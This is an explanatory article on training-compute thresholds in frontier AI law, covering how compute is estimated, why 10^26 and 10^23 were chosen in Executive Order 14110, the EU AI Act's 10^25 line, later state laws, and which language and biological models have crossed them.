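# Training-compute thresholds in frontier AI law: how they were set, how many models cross them, and how they age

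## What training compute is and why a law might count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used that total to decide which models to oversee, setting what writers on AI policy call compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as much, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it belongs in the Act's most heavily regulated class. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of July 2026, still has that number. California and New York have since written 10^26 into state law.

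Lawmakers are worried about what a finished model can do, not about the computation used to train it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a paper on how developers might get around such rules, says laws count training compute mainly because it gives regulators an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. How well this works depends on how closely compute correlates with capability and how fast the largest training runs grow.

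### Operations, and operations per second

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through that structure, compares the output with what it should have been, and adjusts the parameters a little. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, which are numbers that can have a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

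FLOP/s means operations per second. It measures how fast hardware runs, and it relates to FLOP as kilometers per hour relate to kilometers. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" can be read either way. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second" but uses the word for totals.

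*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so could perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips run well below their top speed in real training. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used a total of 10^26 operations for models and a rate of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at that rate could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

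### Six operations per parameter per token

Nobody has to count operations one by one. For the models behind today's chatbots, a short formula gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run.

The six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This forward pass therefore takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token for a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, because at every layer the computer has to calculate one set of corrections for the parameters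 and another to pass back to the previous layer. That adds about 4N, for a total of about 6N per token. Multiplying by D, the number of training tokens, gives the total for the whole run.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The formula works equally well for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

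The formula leaves out the operations a model uses to relate each token to the earlier ones. Their number rises with the length of the text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it is small in wide models. By their expressions, these operations would add about 4 percent to the forward pass for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B handling texts of 8,000 tokens. Because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, the omission matters only to a developer whose model is very close to one.

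A model's headline size can be a misleading guide to its training compute. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those add to the compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters in N. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, therefore takes about as much compute per token as a model that uses all of its 50 billion parameters. A small model can also take a lot of compute if it is trained on enough tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its 36 trillion training tokens bring it to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's total.

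Developers know N and D, but outsiders often don't, because companies have stopped publishing these figures for many leading models. In those cases Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. This is how it arrived at 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Where that information is also missing, Epoch infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's 10^25 threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

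Developers, by contrast, are uncertain about which compute the law requires them to count. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Heim and Koessler would count only the original run.

### Why more compute has tended to bring more ability

The case for compute as a sign of ability starts from an experiment. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

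loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

When the developer splits the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much. Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws. This one held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of departing from the trend at the largest scales. The design of the model hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A lawmaker can therefore set a threshold for total compute and ignore the architecture.

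Lawmakers care about loss only as an indirect sign of risk. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, acknowledge that compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them further. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly. Improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, though fine-tuning usually uses only about 1 percent of the main run's compute. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute.

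Compute also seems to track capability more closely within one developer's methods than between developers. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. If so, ranking the three models by compute would have wrongly put Grok 4 first, but a low enough threshold would still have covered them all.

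Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want thresholds to serve only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. They want tests of the model itself to then be used to decide what safeguards it needs. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society.

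### What a regulator gains by counting

The greatest attraction of training compute is probably that a company can estimate it before training begins. A training run at the frontier costs millions of dollars and ties up tens of thousands of chips, so the company settles the size of the model and the amount of data beforehand, and can calculate 6ND from them. A law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting a partly trained model from theft. Tests of dangerous abilities are a better guide to risk, but they require a model to test, and users can't be counted until people are using the model.

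Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They assume a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they admit is optimistic, and they leave out staff and preliminary experiments. Even so, the amounts are large enough that a high threshold spares universities and most startups without the law having to define either. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, made the link to cost explicit. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million.

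This protection weakens as chips improve. The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. If rental prices fall to match, a $70 million training run costs about $21 million three years later, and smaller companies start to be able to afford runs that cross a threshold meant to exclude them.

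Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game. A company can lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a worse model. Cloud providers can also check the total, since they can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data.

### How fast the largest runs grow

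A fixed legal threshold does not rise as training compute grows. Epoch AI's dashboard estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six times a year. Across all kinds of AI, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly from higher spending. Training costs for frontier models have been rising 3.5-fold a year.

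These growth rates show how long a threshold will stay above the largest training run. If the threshold is k times the largest run, and the largest run grows g-fold a year, models reach it after log k / log g years. A threshold set at five times the largest run lasts one year at fivefold growth and about fourteen months at fourfold growth. Doubling it to ten times the largest run adds only about five months at fivefold growth, for a total of about seventeen months.

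The executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP allows a rough check of the growth trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was almost five times higher, and the trend pointed to a crossing in the spring of 2024. The first model that Epoch AI places above the threshold is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, most of a year late. Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's compute, which works out at almost exactly five times a year over the 23 months between them. Growth therefore matched the trend on average, but the crossing was late because compute for the largest runs rises in big, irregular steps.

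Another pause may have followed. In September 2026 Epoch's largest known run was still Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Transformer reports that the big labs had been putting much of their compute into experiments on better training methods before committing to longer and costlier runs. The labs disclose little, however, so there may be larger runs that Epoch doesn't know about. In November 2026 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was arguing against a draft federal bill written by the AI company Anthropic. The draft had been circulating in Congress since at least October, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) described it.

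Growth in training compute could also slow because developers may stop lengthening training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, although they could compensate by using more chips. Growth of four to five times a year remains the best figure for planning, but it shouldn't be used to predict exact dates.

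By December 2026 the main thresholds, enacted or proposed, were these:

| Instrument | Date | Number | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 | Federal Register |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | In force | European Commission |
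| California SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Vetoed September 2024 | California State Assembly; CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 operations | In force | Orrick |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 10^26 operations | Enacted | CSIS |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | October 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Proposal | 24/7 Wall St. |

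## 2023: Executive Order 14110 sets a reporting line at 10^26

The number 10^26 was already in circulation when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had given it as an example of a possible threshold for defining the models that governments should watch most closely, without recommending it. The paper's 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed everything in it.

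### A number given as an example

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" initially defines a frontier AI model, without a numerical threshold, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data, which developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

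The definition uses the word "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, which meant including models that might turn out harmless. They did not think the models then in use had dangerous abilities, but they thought regulators would be prudent to assume that the next generation might, since nobody could predict when a given ability would appear. The later practice of setting thresholds just above existing models follows fairly directly from this reasoning.

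*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that its definition was unusable as law, because no one had a rigorous method for telling before training whether a planned model would be dangerous. Its appendix considered substitutes. The simplest was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The advantages, which Heim and Koessler also cited later, are that a developer can apply such a threshold before training and that a company able to reach it can probably afford to comply. The drawback is that algorithms improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. The appendix therefore suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models score better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts many sums of money for inflation.

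A few paragraphs later, the paper uses 10^26 again, this time as a possible cutoff for exemptions. Any definition would probably cover too many models, it says, so a regulator might begin by exempting every model below "(say)" 10^26 to spare small and academic developers. It estimates that the compute for a model at that threshold would cost nearly $100 million or more, somewhat above the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated a year later. The exemption would leave a gap, since a company could publish a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further. The paper therefore tentatively suggests minimal rules on publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below whatever number a regulator chose.

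They also considered two alternatives to a fixed number. A regulator could regulate only models that exceed the most capable ones already shown to be safe. That would keep the rules current, but a new model can match an old one on compute and data and still be riskier because of some other difference. A regulator would struggle to tell which differences matter. Some of the contributors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes beyond existing abilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already deployed. This relative threshold would require no prior judgment about danger.

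### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House took up something close to that last idea the same month. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the White House, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models (attack them in search of dangerous behavior), to protect unreleased model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model), and to publish reports on what new models could do.

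The promises about particular models covered only future ones. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not cover systems that were only as capable as GPT-4 or less capable (CNAS, 2023).

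The clause includes no way to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. This matters little in a voluntary commitment, where each company can judge for itself, but a company required by the government to report could try to avoid it by arguing that its new model is better at some things and worse at others. The companies had agreed to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Three months later, the executive order began to cover them, using a compute threshold instead of a comparison between models.

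### What section 4.2 required

The order sets its reporting threshold by training compute, but section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what it can do. The model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception.

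A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. Paul Scharre of CNAS explained why in its commentary *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023): training a foundation model costs tens of millions of dollars, but someone can often train the safeguards away for a few hundred.

A company can't apply a definition like that to a model it hasn't built. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for biological models and a separate one for computing clusters. Commerce never replaced the interim 10^26 threshold.

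The order leaves unclear how the 10^26 threshold relates to its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, noted that the reporting conditions don't require a model to meet that definition, although the reports themselves concern only models that do. The firm thought the drafters had probably assumed that any model above the threshold would meet it. That assumption is safe for the definition's size requirement, since by the 6ND formula a model with only 10 billion parameters would need about 1.7 × 10^15 training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. However, the calculation doesn't show that such a model would be dangerous, and the drafters relied on compute in place of evidence on that point.

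Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. The companies had to keep the government informed, on an ongoing basis, about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
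- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

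The interim trigger refers, in the past tense, to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the duties also cover training that a company has only planned. The two clauses make sense together only if a company compares its planned total with the threshold. The 2024 version of the rule later made this comparison explicit.

CNAS's Scharre noted that the order did not require companies to get government approval before releasing a model, and that it left open what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. A separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies also used 10^26 as a provisional threshold, but it required a report only if the training took place on a very large cluster.

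### Safety reports under a defense production law

A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to impose duties on private companies by executive order. For the reporting rules, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War began. The act lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

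Morrison Foerster did not question the Defense Production Act or its breadth, but left open whether it covered these disclosures. The act's powers depend on its definition of national defense, which includes military and energy production, critical infrastructure, homeland security, and activities directly related to them. Red-team results for a commercial chatbot do not obviously fit that definition.

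In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, explained why the government needed this information. In the proposed rule described below, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment already use AI and would come to depend on dual-use foundation models. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building them. BIS said the government also needed safety test results, because an unreliable model could cause deaths in a military setting, and security details, because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model. It gave a separate reason for including tests for help with biological weapons,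 which was that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the models.

The argument is coherent, but it makes a safety rule look like an industrial survey, and BIS did place the rule among its industrial survey regulations. Because the act makes the information confidential, companies could report without exposing trade secrets, but the public would learn almost nothing. On a Washington AI Network podcast in June 2024 (Washington AI Network, 2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said the order required companies to give the government detailed safety information before they released a system, but the government had no authority to make them publish their training data or similar details. How much the government could compel was ultimately up to Congress.

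### Why the threshold sat just above GPT-4

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Officials who briefed reporters anonymously in October 2023 gave essentially one reason, which was that the threshold was aimed at future models. A senior administration official told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that as far as the official understood, the threshold would catch no system then on the market, and called it "a primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models". Someone at the White House briefing similarly told *Time*, in an account quoted by Morrison Foerster, that current models would fall below the threshold and the next generation of state-of-the-art models would probably cross it.

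The official's hedge was reasonable, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Scharre, relying on leaked information, put it at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. One White House spokesperson seems to have misunderstood the order and told *MIT Technology Review* that the mandate would apply to all future commercial AI models in the United States, but the text of the order contradicts this.

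Buchanan later gave early notice as a second official reason. He described the order as requiring companies to do their safety tests without limiting what they could develop. Early notice explains why the government would want reports before release. It also fits a threshold above existing models, because the government can get early notice only of models that haven't been released, but it doesn't explain why the threshold had to be 10^26.

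Outside writers tend to stress cost as a reason for the threshold. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed among the advantages of compute thresholds that they fall on companies able to pay. The administration wrote something similar only in September 2024, almost a year after the order, when BIS had to certify that its rule would not hurt small businesses. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and observed that the threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use". BIS was describing an effect of the threshold. That effect may also have been a motive in 2023, but none of the officials quoted at the time gave it as one.

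Analysts have since given further reasons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, compares three positions for a threshold. A threshold above the frontier catches models with new abilities that are hard to predict. One at the frontier may catch models that are already dangerous, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden developers for no benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), like Heim and Koessler, treats training compute as a first filter, which fits a duty to report, one of the lightest forms of scrutiny a law can impose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

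The order itself states no such intention. It requires regular updates without saying whether the threshold should rise or fall. Raising it as training runs grow would keep the number of regulated companies small, while lowering it as algorithms improve, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, would help catch every model above a given level of danger. BIS leaned toward raising it when it wrote that future updates might limit how many additional companies the rule reached.

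As a measure of danger, the 10^26 threshold was arbitrary, since nobody had shown that anything changes in a model at that number of operations. The paper that suggested the number introduced it with "for example" and "say", and neither the order nor the officials quoted at its release explained why they chose it over nearby values. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would also have exempted GPT-4 and could have covered its successors.

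The lack of any evidence for 10^26 in particular would have been a much more serious objection if the order had required a license instead of a report. With training compute growing fivefold a year, doubling or halving the threshold moves the first crossing by only about five months. If the threshold misclassified a model, the government missed some information or a large company did some unnecessary paperwork.

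Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models just below the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under the limits in American export controls. The incentive would be strongest for companies that did not want to share sensitive information with the government. Another worry was that any fixed number would go out of date. Scharre thought the order had anticipated this by telling Commerce to revise the thresholds, but he also warned that a model might reach 10^26 soon, since the compute used for large models was doubling roughly every 10 months. At that rate, the fivefold gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the threshold would close in about 23 months, in February 2025. Grok-3 crossed the threshold that month with more than four times the required compute, so compute had grown much faster than Scharre's figure implied.

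### From the first survey to revocation

On January 26, 2024, two days before Commerce's deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. This was the first use of the order's reporting power on AI developers. Buchanan expected later questions to build on testing guidance from the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that was due to publish its first standards that July.

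The order called for ongoing reports, but a survey collects information only once. On September 9, 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, with comments due by October 11, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey.

Under the proposal, a company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. These emails would have been due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the topics in section 4.2, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 more days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven to clarify an answer. After its first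 report, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. The same rules would have applied to any American individual or organization, including universities.

BIS estimated that reporting would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, the most BIS expected, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work. That cost was trivial for companies spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. Confidentiality was probably the greater concern. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

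By the order's first anniversary, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), developers of the most powerful systems had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The department also announced that developers had notified it of test results and training plans. Neither the White House nor the department named a company or a model, and no model is publicly known to have been reported under the order.

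It is unclear which models the red-team results came from, because in October 2024 nobody outside the companies knew of a released model above 10^26. Companies may have reported on models they had not yet released. The survey may also have asked about models below the threshold, since BIS had sent it to developers of "potential" dual-use models and had some freedom to choose the questions. Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act makes it hard to know.

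The Republican platform for the 2024 election had promised to revoke the order. Buchanan still expected more continuity than change when he spoke at a think-tank event that December. He argued that the order had taken "a light touch" and that its main aims were not particularly partisan (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, while the quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but Commerce no longer had instructions to use it on AI developers.

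The order lasted just under fifteen months, and xAI released Grok-3 four weeks after it ended. xAI must have done much of the training while the order was in force. The reporting duty covered planned training, so the company would probably have had to report the run, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

Federal interest in seeing new models before release had returned by May 2026, despite the revocation. The Trump White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models after Anthropic withheld one called Mythos from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump then signed an executive order letting companies give the government access to frontier models for thirty days before release. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, the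 scheme is voluntary and its stated purpose is to let officials find and address cybersecurity threats.

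## Lower triggers for biological models and computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above a certain speed to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model on it. The order's text in the Federal Register includes no explanation for the numbers in the biological and cluster triggers.

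### What biological sequence models do

Biological sequences are strings of letters, four for the building blocks of DNA and twenty for the amino acids in proteins. A developer can train a model on these strings much as on text, by having it predict missing or upcoming letters. Natural sequences come from organisms that survived, so a model that predicts them well also learns something about which sequences work. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that their model rated mutations as especially unlikely at the start of a gene, where a change can do great damage, although nobody had labeled the genes in its training data.

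Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveys nearly a hundred such models, which have a range of uses. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, ProGen proposes new proteins, and other models find the stretches of DNA that regulate genes. General-purpose models learn from unlabeled sequences, and researchers then adapt them to particular tasks.

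*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argues that accurate predictions speed up the development of pathogens as well as vaccines. It adds that someone could use design tools to evade the DNA screening that manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences.

### Why the threshold was a thousand times lower

The most likely reason is that biological models are small. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* warned that rules written for large language models might work poorly for biological tools, which need less compute. The largest model in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The 6ND formula puts its training compute at 6 × 10^23 operations, about twice GPT-3's total and less than a hundredth of the general threshold. A biological model also spends all of its training on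 biology, so each operation presumably adds more biological ability than it would in a chatbot.

CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* noted that the lower threshold meant more oversight for biological models than for general ones. That makes sense if a biological model is more dangerous than a chatbot of the same size, but the drafters did not yet have much evidence about whether it is. The order directed the Secretary of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks, but the threshold took effect before anyone could do the study.

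The biological threshold also departed from the practice of setting thresholds just above existing models. The general threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, while the biological one was a sixth of xTrimoPGLM-100B's. However, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed that model, and Epoch AI names no American biological model that exceeded the threshold at the time.

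A threshold this low does little to spare small developers. If Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations scales proportionally, renting the chips for 10^23 costs about $70,000. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 report on 1,196 models, puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the "high millions of dollars", which would imply several hundred thousand for 10^23. A well-funded university lab could afford either amount, and universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. The order's cluster provision named individuals and other organizations as well as companies, but the duty to report models fell only on "companies", so the biological trigger, read literally, may have missed most of the field.

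The order also required a dual-use foundation model to have at least tens of billions of parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after only about 1.7 trillion tokens, and a smaller one can get there with more data. A model could therefore cross the biological threshold but be too small to count as a dual-use foundation model, and it would have been unclear what, if anything, the company had to report.

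### What "primarily" leaves unclear

The order doesn't define "primarily", but the natural reading is that biological sequences must make up more than half of the training data. Under that reading, the trigger probably didn't cover Galactica-120B, a language model for science that Epoch AI used as an example. Galactica was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases, but most of the data was text.

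A much larger model could avoid the lower threshold in the same way. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically sees around 10 trillion tokens, so its developer could include all of these sequences and they would make up only 14 percent of the training data. About 1.4 × 10^24 operations would then go to training on proteins, more than twice the total used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B, but the model would cross neither of the order's thresholds. A rule that counted only operations on biological data would have covered the model, although developers would have had to track how they divided their compute.

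It is also unclear whether "primarily" refers to the whole of training or only to its last stage. Llama-molinst-protein-7b, another of Epoch AI's examples, is a general language model that researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins and other molecules. Its training data as a whole is mostly ordinary text.

The words "biological sequence data" narrow the trigger further. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a language model trained on common biology workflows, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026). The old trigger would apply to it only if most of its training data consisted of sequences, however useful biologists find it. Models that design small molecules, one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 database, often learn from chemical data instead. The trigger would have missed those models, although the order listed chemical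 weapons among its concerns.

### Which models crossed 10^23

In its first survey, Epoch AI found more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold. It also estimated that training compute in the field had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the successors of a model trained with 10^22 operations would cross the threshold in about a year.

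Training compute grew much more slowly among the largest models. Epoch AI later looked only at the four largest protein language models at any given time and found that growth had slowed around May 2021 to about 3.7-fold a year (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.0). This estimate is rough because it rests on 18 models, but the largest models since 2023 also point to a slowdown. If compute had grown eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023, the largest biological model of February 2025 would have used about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Evo 2, the largest model at that time, used about an eighth of that.

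Evo 2 was released as a preprint on February 19, 2025, thirty days after President Trump revoked the order, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi and colleagues estimate its compute at 2.25 × 10^24 operations and list ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, at 1.07 × 10^24. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force, so the reporting duty appears to have applied.

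The closest rival to Evo 2 with a published compute figure is EDEN, which the British company Basecamp Research announced in January 2026. The company described EDEN's 1.95 × 10^24 operations as "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models", but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about eleven times higher. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that EDEN has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens, which gives a slightly lower total of 1.6 × 10^24 under the 6ND formula. In May 2026 the nonprofit Biohub released ESMC, a family of protein models. The largest used 2.37 × 10^23 operations, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, and has only 6 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

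| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 | Epoch AI |
| ESM3 98B | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | Brixi and colleagues |
| Evo 2 40B | February 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 | Brixi and colleagues |
| EDEN 28B | January 2026 | 1.95 × 10^24 | 19.5 | Basecamp Research |
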